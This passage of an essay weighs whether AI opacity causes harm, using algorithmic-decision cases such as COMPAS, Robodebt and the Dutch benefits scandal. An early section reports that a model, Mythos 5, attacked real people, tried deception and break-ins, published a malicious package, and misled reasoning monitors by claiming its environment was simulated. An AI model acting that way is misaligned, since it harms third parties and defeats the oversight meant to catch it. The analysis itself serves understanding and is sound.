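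Amodei values interpretability partly because a scan of a model's internals could test the model without relying on its behaviour. Developers would train the model by other methods and use the scan only to check the result. He warns against training models on what the scan shows, because a model could then learn to look good on the scan, which would no longer be an independent check.

### Low risk because of limited ability

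Anthropic's case for the safety of its models depends on more than their aims. Its *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act undetected, that severe and widespread misalignment is unlikely to have escaped notice, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm. One limitation it mentions is that models may be aware of being evaluated more often than the company believes.

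METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the risk was probably low as of July, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They put much less weight on the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They had access only to Anthropic's internal version of the report. The company could have vetoed the review but didn't remove anything from it.

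The review supports the first three premises and denies the fourth, for the models of July 2026. That is reassuring only until developers build more capable models. METR was already less comfortable about AI systems that speed up AI research. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from such systems was also low, but found it plausible that the July models had crossed Anthropic's threshold for an early warning.

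Outsiders who want to check such judgements also face ordinary secrecy. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. Publishing that evidence might not settle the question, though, because researchers at both organisations were very unsure what much of it meant.

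To cause a catastrophe, a capable model would also need access to money, machines or people. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that people can limit the power they give it. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a sufficiently capable model to get around such limits by deceiving people or breaking into computers. In July, Mythos 5 attempted both with only an internet connection. It failed, but AISI writes that several attempts came close to succeeding and that stopping them depended on human vigilance.

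### Would understanding have prevented the July incident?

If everyone at AISI had fully understood Mythos 5, they would have known that it might attack strangers when it got stuck, and they would almost certainly have cut off its internet access or watched it more closely. In that sense, opacity was a cause of the incident.

But the conditions of the test were causes too, and AISI could have changed them without knowing anything about the model's weights:

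- AISI had deliberately connected the agents to the open internet, so that they could download tools.
- It had switched off the filters that normally block misuse for hacking, because it wanted to measure everything the models could do.
- In some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to think that the task had no solution within the rules, although the agent also misbehaved in some runs with a correct prompt.
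- Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone.
- Nobody had set up monitoring to watch the runs as they happened.

The activity lasted from 25 to 28 July, when AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving one of its systems. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour. The people who had resisted the attack didn't need to understand the model. The maintainer judged the code on its merits, and a member of the public who found the code suspicious opened it in an isolated environment.

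Anthropic's four other incidents had a simpler cause. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left them connected. In the worst case, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then used credentials from one of those systems to enter a security company's database. Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended.

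Another of these incidents took place in January 2026, but Anthropic discovered it only in August. Anthropic had an enormous number of records, and its first search covered about 141,000 of them but missed the relevant ones. Those records were ordinary text that an employee could have read at any time, so complexity opacity did not cause the delay.

Each of these causes affected a different one of the three factors in expected harm. Opacity made a fault more likely, because Anthropic supplied a model without knowing that it had a dangerous tendency. Poor monitoring made it less likely that anyone would catch the fault in time, and access to the open internet increased the damage the fault could do. Lowering any one of these factors would have reduced the risk.

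Isolation and monitoring may work less well against more capable agents. In July the agents did not try to break out of AISI's test environment. A more capable model might try and succeed, and developers would then have more need to know its aims in advance. Opacity therefore explains the danger from future systems better than it explains the 2026 incidents, in which the simplest precautions were missing.

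### Understanding without safety

A computer program can do harm even if people understand it. In May 2017 the WannaCry program spread to more than 200,000 computers and locked their files for ransom. A security researcher examined the program and soon found a way to stop it spreading, but understanding it didn't unlock anyone's files, and hospitals in England had already cancelled appointments. Microsoft had published a fix for the underlying weakness two months earlier, but people still had to install it.

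A chess engine that uses a neural network can be opaque and play far better than any human, yet still be harmless. Its only outputs are chess moves, so nobody has to worry about what goals it might have.

These examples refute the claim that opacity is dangerous in itself, but not the four-premise argument, which also assumes that the model is capable. They also show that a developer can avoid the argument's conclusion either by discovering the model's aims or by making sure that the model can't do much harm whatever its aims are.

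Several researchers doubt that interpretability will make the first way possible. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that a model too large to store on many computers may have no explanation short enough for a person to grasp. They point out that years of work on individual parts of networks have produced few practical results. They would rather study large-scale patterns in a model's internal values, as a meteorologist studies storms without following every molecule. Research on neurons has since advanced, but mostly by describing parts better, which is the approach they criticise.

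Nanda reaches a similar conclusion in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), although interpretability is his own field. He thinks behavioural tests can't provide high confidence either, and recommends using interpretability as one of several imperfect safeguards.

If Nanda, Hendrycks and Hiscott are right, their views undermine Amodei's plan more than his argument. The premise that nobody can read a model's aims would stay true for longer than he hopes, which would strengthen the case for limiting what models can do. Yudkowsky and Soares could accept this as a further reason for a ban. Nanda's combination of safeguards is less drastic, but it depends on the safeguards failing for different reasons, like the two tests in the calculation.

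Anthropic checked whether its newer monitoring would have caught the incident in which Mythos 5 published the malicious package. The monitors that can block an agent's actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour, but those that review an agent's written reasoning afterwards would have missed it. Mythos 5 had mistakenly written in its reasoning that the environment was simulated, and these monitors would have missed the incident because they accepted that claim.

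## When secrecy prevents people from challenging a decision

AISI and Anthropic could read everything that Mythos 5 wrote during its attacks, but people who lose a job or a benefit because of a score often can't find out how it was calculated. In three American court cases and a Dutch scandal, people could not check the calculations that officials used against them, mostly because a company or government office kept those calculations secret. In one of these cases, the hidden calculation was little more than addition.

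### A sentence in Wisconsin

Prosecutors in Wisconsin accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing from a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge received a report showing that Loomis had scored high on all three scales of COMPAS, the risk tool that a list of three rules can match for accuracy. The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community", ruled out probation and sentenced him to six years in prison and five under supervision.

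Loomis could see his scores and a list of 21 questions with his answers, such as how many times police had arrested him (12), so he could have corrected a wrong answer. Neither he nor the judge knew how much each answer counted, because the company that developed COMPAS treated this as a trade secret.

The secrecy left even basic facts in dispute. Loomis believed that COMPAS gave men higher scores because of their sex. The state's lawyers said it only compared each offender with others of the same sex. Neither side had the formula, which would have settled the question.

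In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. The justices reasoned that Loomis could check the answers and use other evidence to dispute the scores, and that the judge had seen the same report he had. But they said judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. They also required every COMPAS report to carry written warnings that the formula is secret, that nobody had tested the tool on people in Wisconsin, and that some studies suggest it rates too many minority offenders as high risk. A judge who reads these warnings still can't tell whether a particular defendant's score is accurate, too high or too low.

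It is hard to say whether the secrecy harmed Loomis. The judge later said the sentence "would have been exactly the same" without COMPAS. If so, publishing the formula would not have changed his sentence. However, the judge was defending his own decision, and people can be wrong about their reasons. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but called the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS "a significant problem". Her colleagues had refused a brief from the company that made COMPAS. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017 (SCOTUSblog, *Loomis v. Wisconsin*).

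### Teachers who could not check their scores

Houston's school district used a secret score to help decide which teachers to dismiss. The software company SAS calculated it by comparing the progress of a teacher's students in standardised tests with the Texas average. SAS then divided the difference by its standard error, which measures how far the estimate might be off by chance. A score below −2 put a teacher in the lowest of five categories. The district aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

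A small mistake could therefore matter a lot. Suppose the score depended on a simple class average, and a class of 25 fell 2.98 points short of the expected progress, with a standard error of 1.5. The teacher's result would be −2.98/1.5, or about −1.99. If someone entered one student's mark one point too low, the average would drop by 0.04 and the result would fall to about −2.01.

SAS kept its code and methods secret from both the teachers and the district, which never audited the scores. The *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) of the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas records that even the teachers' expert, who had far more access to the code than a teacher would, couldn't reproduce the scores. The district also told teachers that correcting one score would require SAS to repeat the analysis for the whole district, which would be expensive and might change every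 other teacher's score.

Judge Stephen Smith compared the teachers to two air traffic controllers who had lost their jobs after a drug test. Their urine samples no longer existed, so the controllers couldn't have them retested, and an appeals court had ruled that this was unfair. The district objected that the teachers had no right to SAS's trade secrets. Smith agreed, but replied that the district had no right to dismiss people based on scores they couldn't check, and that it could drop the policy without disclosing the secrets.

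His ruling only allowed this part of the case to continue, and the two sides settled in October 2017 without anyone publishing the formula. According to a union press release reprinted by Ravitch (2017), the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they couldn't independently test or challenge. The American Federation of Teachers said this ended such dismissals in practice, because the district had no contractor able or willing to meet that standard.

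Smith rejected the teachers' separate argument that the scores measured teaching too poorly to be lawful. He held that the US Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools which may produce only marginal results". If SAS had published everything, the teachers could have checked their scores, but the district might still have been free to dismiss them based on a bad measure.

### A budget formula in Idaho

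In Idaho, disclosure revealed that the formula itself was faulty. The state pays for care that lets adults with developmental disabilities live at home instead of in an institution. It cut their budgets without explaining why, by as much as 42% according to the ACLU of Idaho's *Amended Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2014). Officials called the reasons "trade secrets", according to *K.W. v. Armstrong*, the ACLU of Idaho's account of the case.

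The calculation was simple enough that an accountant could have followed every step. An assessor filled in a form about a person's needs, and software added or subtracted an amount for each answer. One woman's budget started at $24,476.75. The software subtracted $3,190.68 because of her age and added $8,881.87 because of her living situation, bringing the budget to $30,167.94 before adjustments for her other answers.

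A court order forced the state to release its methods, and the lawyers for the people affected could then examine how officials had built the tool. The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) lists what they found:

- Officials had started with 3,512 people's records, but errors and missing data left only 733 that the software could use. One record they threw out showed a budget of $24 million.
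- The state's own staff estimated that the tool gave between 10% and 15% of people too little money.
- Officials knew they should recalculate the tool every year but had not done so, and had never checked how many budgets were too low.
- When staff had still been reviewing budgets on request, they had raised 62% of them. The state had since abolished these reviews.

The last figure probably overstates the error rate, since people with low budgets had more reason to ask for a review. But the judge, Lynn Winmill, had enough other evidence to rule that the tool was so unreliable that using it to cut budgets was unconstitutional. Careless work produced the formula's faults, but secrecy also helped cause the harm, because it kept the people most likely to find those faults from examining the formula.

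### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

About 583,000 households in the Netherlands were receiving childcare benefit when the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, investigated how the tax office handled claims. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the office used a model to score claims by how likely they were to contain mistakes. Officials then reviewed the claims the model selected. One input was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and Amnesty found that people who weren't citizens got higher scores (DutchNews, *Tax office algorithm led to racial profiling*, 2021).

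Parents couldn't find out why the tax office had selected them. Amnesty says the reviewing officials received no reasons for a high score either. The office also kept secret blacklists of suspected fraudsters, and being on one raised a parent's risk score, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. Some parents who asked for their files in 2019 received pages that were almost completely blacked out.

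The Dutch tax authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, according to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021). For years, a parent who couldn't prove a small part of their childcare costs might have to repay the whole year's benefit, often thousands of euros. This rule, which was not part of the model, caused much of the harm. Officials also found many of their targets without the model, by investigating everyone who used a suspected childcare agency. Publishing the model would probably have exposed its use of nationality much sooner, but innocent parents would still have faced ruinous demands unless the repayment rule changed too.

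Disclosure had large effects once it came. The data protection authority found three uses of nationality unlawful. According to a Dutch government memo, the authority called two of them discriminatory, including the one in risk selection, but didn't consider them racial discrimination or ethnic profiling. Amnesty called the model racial profiling. With the facts disclosed, the two could argue about this. In December 2020 the government promised each recognised victim at least €30,000, and in January 2021 it resigned. The authority later fined the tax office €2.75 million, as Computable reports.

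In a later letter, the Dutch government told parliament that nationality had also entered the model through the age of a person's citizen service number. Immigrants usually have newer numbers. Earlier letters had not explicitly addressed this. The tax office had stopped using the model in November 2019 because it needed the staff for a growing backlog of objections and complaints. It shut the model down for good in July 2020 because it broke the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. The Dutch government acknowledges that managers approved the model's privacy assessment only in March 2021, eight months after the shutdown. In May 2026, NL Times reported that a commission wanted a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination.

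### Why institutions owe people an explanation

In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh calls what these people lacked informed self-advocacy, the ability to look after their own interests. Courts, employers and benefits offices have power over people who often can't avoid them. Those people need to be able to plan under an institution's rules, and to object when it breaks the rules or when the rules are unfair. They can do neither without knowing what the rules are and how the institution applied them.

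A Houston teacher needed to know what would improve her score next year and whether last year's was correct. Vredenburgh thinks people also need to know why an institution has a rule. A Dutch parent who learned that citizenship raised the risk score would have wanted to know what could justify that.

Experts can do some of this checking for everyone. The Dutch authority discovered the misuse of nationality without any parent having to understand the model. But an auditor who studies thousands of files is unlikely to notice that one person's form lists an arrest that never happened. That person would notice at once if they could see the form and knew that the arrest mattered.

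### Trade secrets, gaming and cost

Companies say they won't develop useful tools if competitors can copy them. A court can often protect both sides by limiting who sees the secret. Idaho's budget tool relied on scores from a copyrighted booklet, in which assessors recorded details such as how well a person could copy a circle. The state let people look at the booklet but banned it from appeal hearings, so nobody could prove a scoring mistake there. Winmill ordered the state to allow the necessary pages into hearings and suggested a protective order to stop people from spreading them.

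Cryptography can also help. In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Joshua Kroll and colleagues propose that an office publish a cryptographic commitment to its rule, which fixes the rule without revealing it. The office could later prove that it had applied that rule to a particular person, while still keeping the rule secret. This would stop officials from secretly changing the rule for someone they disliked, but it wouldn't show whether the rule was fair.

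Insisting on openness can cause delays. Idaho promised in a settlement to replace its budget tool and chose a new one whose publisher wouldn't let the public see the manual. A judge ruled in 2023 that hiding the manual from people throughout the process, including appeals, "defies logic", according to the ACLU of Idaho. The publisher then refused to work with the state, which had to start again. The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision & Order* (2025) held the state in contempt for its delays, and in November 2025 the state still had no new system. In the meantime, people could keep their earlier budgets if these were higher. The state could have avoided this setback by asking about the manual before it chose the tool, but nobody thought to ask, including the plaintiffs' lawyers who helped evaluate the tool.

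Another objection is that people will cheat if they know the rules. The booklet's publisher warned that people would be coached to give the right answers. Whether they can cheat depends on what the rule measures. A defendant can't change how often police have arrested him, and if he lowers his risk score by finding a job, he and the public both benefit. The objection is much stronger for fraud checks. If an office announces that it checks every claim above €1,000, dishonest people will claim €999. The office could keep that limit secret, check some smaller claims at random, and still tell the people it accuses what evidence it has against them.

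Explanations also take staff time, and Houston's district said that correcting a single score would be very costly. But secrecy is expensive too, and by 2016 the Idaho court had ordered the state to pay $400,234 in legal fees to the other side. Winmill also expected written standards for appeals to save money by making hearings quicker.

### Records of design, data and tests

These replies work best for formulas that people can understand once they are public. If a benefits office used a large neural network, claimants would learn almost nothing from the published weights. Kroll argues in *The fallacy of inscrutability* (2018) that outsiders could still hold the office to account. People would have chosen the network's purpose and data, tested it and decided it was good enough to use. If they had to record these steps, outsiders could judge whether they did them properly.

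The Idaho case supports Kroll's argument. The most damaging evidence concerned the discarded records and the missing tests, and lawyers could have used such evidence against a neural network too. People could also see, without knowing the formula, that Wisconsin had failed to test COMPAS on its own population.

Records are less useful to someone challenging a single decision. A network may have excellent test results and still be wrong about a particular claimant, who will want to know which facts counted against her. Kroll's argument is also harder to apply to a general-purpose language model, because its developers can't list all its uses and it may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

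### Seeing without the power to act

In *Seeing without knowing* (2018), Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argue that transparency achieves little if nobody can act on what they see. It may even do harm by making it look as though people could have protected themselves.

In Idaho, people could appeal against a budget, but the officer who heard the appeal had no authority to change it. Managers could raise a budget only for reasons of "health and safety", which nobody had defined in writing. Almost 39% of the people in the programme had no legal guardian, and the state paid nobody to prepare their appeals. When a lawyer asked how the state made sure that people with no one to help them could appeal, a manager said she was not aware that it did anything.

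Most of these people could not have used a published formula themselves. It helped them because lawyers worked on the case for years and a judge could order the state to stop. Winmill also required the state to find a suitable representative for each person before confirming a cut.

### What European law requires

Article 22 of the EU's GDPR restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that seriously affect someone, such as refusing a loan. Where the law allows such a decision, the person must usually be able to contest it and have a human review it. Article 15 gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

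An institution might try to avoid these rules by having an employee approve each score. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22), decided in February 2025, the court explained what people are entitled to know. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check had rated her too great a risk. The court ruled that the credit agency had to explain, in a form she could understand, how it had used her data to reach that result. The agency might meet this duty by telling her how far different data would have changed the result, but not by just sending her a complicated formula.

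The judges also ruled that a company claiming trade secrecy must show the information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's. National law can't automatically bar access to trade secrets. Loomis had no equivalent procedure, since the Wisconsin justices never saw the COMPAS formula either.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation even when a computer doesn't make the decision alone. It covers decisions that institutions base on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including many used for benefits, credit, hiring and criminal justice. A person whom such a decision seriously harms can ask the institution what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. But the Act doesn't cover software that only follows rules people wrote by hand, so an office could still use a secret points system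 without having to explain its decisions under Article 86.

Article 86 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amendments of 2026 postponed the main duties for these high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act from those duties, so its date appears unchanged. However, the postponed chapter also defines which systems are high-risk, and a company could argue that nobody can use the right to an explanation until that definition applies. Until December 2027, a person who wants an explanation will therefore usually have a stronger case under the GDPR.

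## Harm that came from how statistical systems were used

Software that only follows handwritten rules can do great harm, even if anyone could understand the rules. Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's government demanded money it had no legal right to from more than 400,000 people, based on little more than division. Such cases support the view that AI is dangerous because of the choices people make around a model, rather than because it is opaque. People choose what the model predicts, whom to use it on, who has to prove that a result is right or wrong, and whether anyone can appeal. One way to test this view is to ask, in well-documented cases, whether the harm would have happened if everyone concerned had fully understood the model.

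### Robodebt

Robodebt was the popular name for a scheme to recover overpaid benefits in Australia. Benefits there depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but employers often reported earnings to the tax office for a much longer period. The Department of Human Services compared the two sets of records by computer. If they differed and the person didn't explain why, the software usually divided the reported earnings evenly among the fortnights and recalculated the benefit.

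Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the tax year, then loses her job and lives on benefits for the second half. She correctly reports that she earned nothing while on benefits, but the software spreads her annual income evenly over 26 fortnights and treats her as earning A$1,000 in each. In a simplified version of the rules, the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100, so someone earning A$1,000 would be entitled to only A$50. The software therefore calculates that she was overpaid A$450 in each of her 13 fortnights on benefits, and the department demands A$5,850, although she owes nothing.

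This was common. The social policy researcher Peter Whiteford analysed government data for the official inquiry and summarised the results in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*. Among people with earnings, about 5% of those on unemployment benefit and less than 3% of those on youth payments had a stable income over the year. Deanna Amato, whose court case led the government to admit that the scheme was unlawful, had worked full-time for six months before she became a student and claimed benefits. She told the inquiry it was "really obvious" that the department had averaged her earnings over the whole year.

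The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found in July 2023 that averaging was inaccurate and broke Australia's social security law. Catherine Holmes, who led the inquiry, called averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology" in a preface reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). She was startled by how many other ways the scheme had failed the public. Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude* puts the unlawful debts at A$1.73 billion. The government collected more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023), and agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement in 2020. The inquiry also heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

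Many people understood the calculation, but that was not enough to stop the scheme. The public was criticising it heavily by the end of 2016, and tribunal members ruled against averaging in numerous cases, but the government continued the scheme until November 2019. The New Daily reports that officials ignored serious questions and advice about whether the scheme was legal.

Secrecy probably made the scheme last longer. *Accountability and justice*, a report by the Senate Standing Committees on Community Affairs, includes a section on "the deliberate withholding of information". Whiteford wrote about averaging in 2017, but he recalls thinking that the benefits agency couldn't possibly have used it. A person who received a demand and didn't know how the department had calculated it would have had even more trouble objecting.

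Robodebt did more damage by making people disprove their debts than by miscalculating them. A mismatch between tax and benefit records is a good reason to ask someone about it, but under Robodebt it became a debt unless the person could explain it satisfactorily, sometimes for work they had done more than five years earlier. If officials had used the same software only to decide whose employer to contact, its mistakes would have wasted some staff time, and very few people would have received a false demand.

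### Exam grades without exams

In March 2020 the British government cancelled that summer's exams in England because of the coronavirus. Each pupil was to get the grade they would most likely have achieved, according to the summary of *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), by the exams regulator, Ofqual. Teachers proposed a grade for every pupil and ranked the pupils in each subject, but some teachers were likely to be more generous than others.

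Ofqual therefore adjusted the grades with a statistical method. For all but small groups of pupils, the method started from the grades that the same school had achieved in that subject in recent years. It changed this pattern somewhat if the new pupils had done better or worse in earlier exams, then assigned the grades in rank order. Suppose 20 pupils at a school take physics each year, and usually two get an A and nobody gets the top grade, A*. If this year's pupils have similar earlier results, the two highest-ranked pupils get an A. A brilliant pupil may therefore get too low a grade even if the method predicts the school's overall results correctly.

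Critics saw this problem before pupils received their results. A letter in Schools Week's *John Dickens* (2021), a file of correspondence, warned that the method would judge pupils "on their schools' prior attainment and not on individual merit" and would penalise improving schools. Ofqual published the full details on 13 August, the day pupils received their A-level grades, which decide many university places. After protests, pupils got the higher of the calculated grade and the grade their teachers had proposed, as Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) records.

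Opacity affected when people objected to the method more than whether it harmed them. The method would have been just as unfair to the brilliant physics pupil if everyone had understood it. Publishing it earlier might have helped, because the protests could have started before anyone lost a university place.

Every alternative open to Ofqual also had drawbacks. Giving pupils the higher of two grades protected individuals but raised overall results, making them harder to compare with those of other years. Even with a perfect explanation of the formula, the government would still have had to choose which group to disappoint.

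### Health costs and health needs

American hospitals use prediction software to choose patients for programmes that provide extra care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one widely used product and found that black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. The product predicted how much a patient's care would cost, and hospitals used the prediction as a measure of how ill the patient was. But black patients had less access to care, so their care cost less than that of equally ill white patients.

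The mistake is in the target variable, the quantity that developers chose for the model to predict, so a more accurate model would not have solved the problem. For example, two patients may be equally ill, but one sees specialists regularly and costs $10,000 a year, while the other struggles to get appointments and costs $6,000. If the programme admits everyone with a predicted cost above $8,000, a model that predicts both costs perfectly will admit only the first patient.

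Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that if patients with the same score were equally ill whatever their race, black patients' share of those automatically selected for extra help would rise from 17.7% to 46.5%. This was a projection, and no hospital had made the change. Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms* reports that in a separate test, the researchers reduced the algorithm's bias by 84% by changing what it predicted.

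Knowing how the model worked would not have been enough to prevent this harm. Someone could have memorised every number in it without noticing anything wrong, because it did what its developers had asked. If hospital managers had known that costs understated black patients' needs, many would surely have wanted a different target, but this was a fact about American healthcare that nobody could have read from the weights. Obermeyer and colleagues discovered the problem by comparing the scores with patients' health records.

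### Amsterdam's careful attempt

These three systems had obvious faults that a more careful institution might have avoided. Amsterdam's welfare department tried to be more careful with Smart Check, a model it developed from 2021 to decide which benefit applications needed a closer look. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register, where public bodies describe the systems they use, Smart Check used 15 facts about each application, and an employee examined the applications it flagged. The city trained it on past applications and tested it for bias.

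The Digital Speaker's *Amsterdam's AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare* identifies the model as an "explainable boosting machine", which is closely related to the pneumonia model whose curves let doctors spot the effect of asthma. Officials could therefore see how each fact changed the score. They also consulted people outside the department and left out sensitive facts such as nationality.

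In early tests the model still flagged migrants and men unfairly often. The city gave some training cases more weight to correct this, then piloted the model on real applications. The Rainforest Journalism Fund reports that some bias remained in the pilot, including against women, and that the city scrapped the system. Officials had also found it ineffective, according to the Pulitzer Center. The city later gave journalists several versions of the algorithm, along with data on how it had treated real applicants.

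A model can therefore be readable, use no openly sensitive facts, and still be biased. People can see how a curve affects the score without knowing who will apply next month. But Smart Check isn't simply a case of a harmful readable model, because the city measured the model's effects, kept an employee between the score and the decision, and stopped using it. If the tax office in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal had done the same, far fewer parents would have suffered.

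### Seven objections to predicting people

The failures in Amsterdam and in American hospitals may have a common cause. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) argue that better engineering can't remove certain faults from "predictive optimization", which means using machine learning to predict something about a person's future and then making a decision about that person based on the prediction.

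They use college admissions to explain what counts as predictive optimization. A college is using it if a model predicts each applicant's first-year marks and the college admits those with the highest predictions. Admitting everyone above a certain test score doesn't count, and neither does training a model to imitate past admissions officers.

Of the four cases, only the health-cost system clearly meets this definition. Robodebt and the exam method did not use machine learning, and Smart Check seems closer to imitating officials, because it learned which past applications had required investigation. The paper therefore supports part of the rival view but can't explain everything that went wrong in Australia or England.

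Wang and colleagues examined 387 articles, reports and web pages, found 47 possible examples, and studied eight in detail, including COMPAS and the health-cost product. They raise seven objections:

| Objection | Example |
|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | A student is likely to drop out because she is moving to another city, so extra tutoring won't keep her |
| The target variable isn't what people care about | Courts want to predict crimes, but developers only have records of arrests |
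| The training data come from a different population | In some places that use one bail tool, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in its training data |
| Many social outcomes are hard to predict | People sometimes commit crimes on the spur of the moment |
| Adjusting a model can't remove the causes of unequal results | A score can predict who will miss a court hearing, but helping people get there may do more good |
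| Proper appeals use up the promised savings | Staff have to explain decisions, correct records and review complaints |
| People change their behaviour | A proposed score for allocating kidneys would have favoured patients whose kidneys failed early, giving others less reason to look after theirs |

Opacity is directly involved in only one of these objections, the one about appeals. Wang and colleagues point out that the credit-scoring company FICO chose simpler models partly because people could interpret them, but its scores still have many problems. A readable model can also help with some of the other objections, as the asthma curve did with the first.

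The paper also gives an invented example in which the state of "West Dakota" replaces its minimum driving age with a model that predicts who will have an accident. Accidents fall at first, but families start moving to richer neighbourhoods to improve their children's scores, and teenagers can't find out in advance when they will qualify. A minimum age predicts accidents much less accurately, but it has other qualities people want from a rule, since everyone knows when they will reach it and nobody can reach it sooner by moving house.

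The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues defend prediction with a good counterexample. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs only a forecast, because carrying it has no effect on the rain. They think many policy decisions are like this. Wang and colleagues reply that they found no such decision among their cases. Setting bail, for instance, can change whether a defendant reoffends, so a court needs to know the effect of each option as well as how risky the defendant is. Wang and all three co-authors later worked with Liu, Raji and colleagues on this gap between predicting and intervening, in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025).

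Wang and colleagues conclude that such systems should count as illegitimate until developers answer the objections. The evidence is concrete for COMPAS on six of the seven objections, but only partial or circumstantial on all seven for Velogica, a life-insurance product. A court that gives up its risk score still has to decide whom to release, and may rely on judges who predict worse. Wang and colleagues accept that legitimacy depends partly on the alternatives, and suggest simple categories or a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard. A lottery might suit college places, but they concede that it may not suit bail.

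### Markets, bureaucracies and grain

Large language models don't fit this definition well, because most of their uses don't involve predicting one person's future. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) extends the focus on institutions to these models. It compares them with writing, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use information that others have gathered. A market price, for example, summarises a lot of information about production, and a buyer can act on it without understanding the details.

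Every such summary leaves something out, which can be dangerous. Farrell and colleagues write that central banks reduced the economy to a few important variables and paid little attention to housing, where the instability behind the 2008 financial crisis was building. They expect language models to be least accurate in situations that were rare in their training text. Like Pasquinelli and Joler, they want the public to ask who gains and who loses from a technology instead of treating it as a mysterious mind.

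*AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) develops the argument with an example from nineteenth-century Chicago. Merchants sorted grain into a few grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect every load. Suppose the top grade allowed up to 2% dirt. The owner of a grain elevator could buy 1,000 bushels with 1% dirt, and another 1,000 with 3% dirt at a lower price. He could then mix them and sell all 2,000 bushels as top grade, since the mixture had 2% dirt, while the farmers who had sold him the dirtier grain got nothing extra.

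Anyone could have understood the grading rule, but farmers still found it hard to organise against it because the unfairness was difficult to explain and the elevator owners controlled the mixing. The example shows that a simple classification can shift money from one group to another. It doesn't show that complexity is harmless, and Farrell and Shalizi acknowledge that much of what happens inside a language model remains opaque.

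### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, regards AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, as they have with electricity. They expect most of its risks to come from how people deploy it. They report that most of the roughly 50 applications collected for *Against Predictive Optimization* use decades-old statistical methods and simple, interpretable models. If so, people have done a great deal of harm with models that an expert could read.

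Narayanan and Kapoor's example of fraudulent emails shows why inspecting a model may not reveal how people will misuse it. A criminal may ask a language model for a persuasive message to a company's employee, and a marketing department may ask for much the same thing. They differ in what they do with the message. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore trust email filters and staff training more than attempts to build a model that nobody can misuse.

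But opacity played a larger role in one of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples. The healthcare company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in tests it was partly detecting cases that doctors had already recognised. In hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. Narayanan and Kapoor write that such errors are hard to catch in complex models with many inputs. The hospitals would probably have refused to use the tool if they had understood what it relied on. A trial on new patients could also have exposed the fault, as it could have with the networks that learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from.

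Narayanan and Kapoor's view depends on organisations behaving cautiously, not on AI remaining weak. They expect organisations to let a system make consequential decisions only after it has performed well on less important tasks. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they reject the idea that a disappointing new model supports their view, so an impressive one doesn't automatically refute it.

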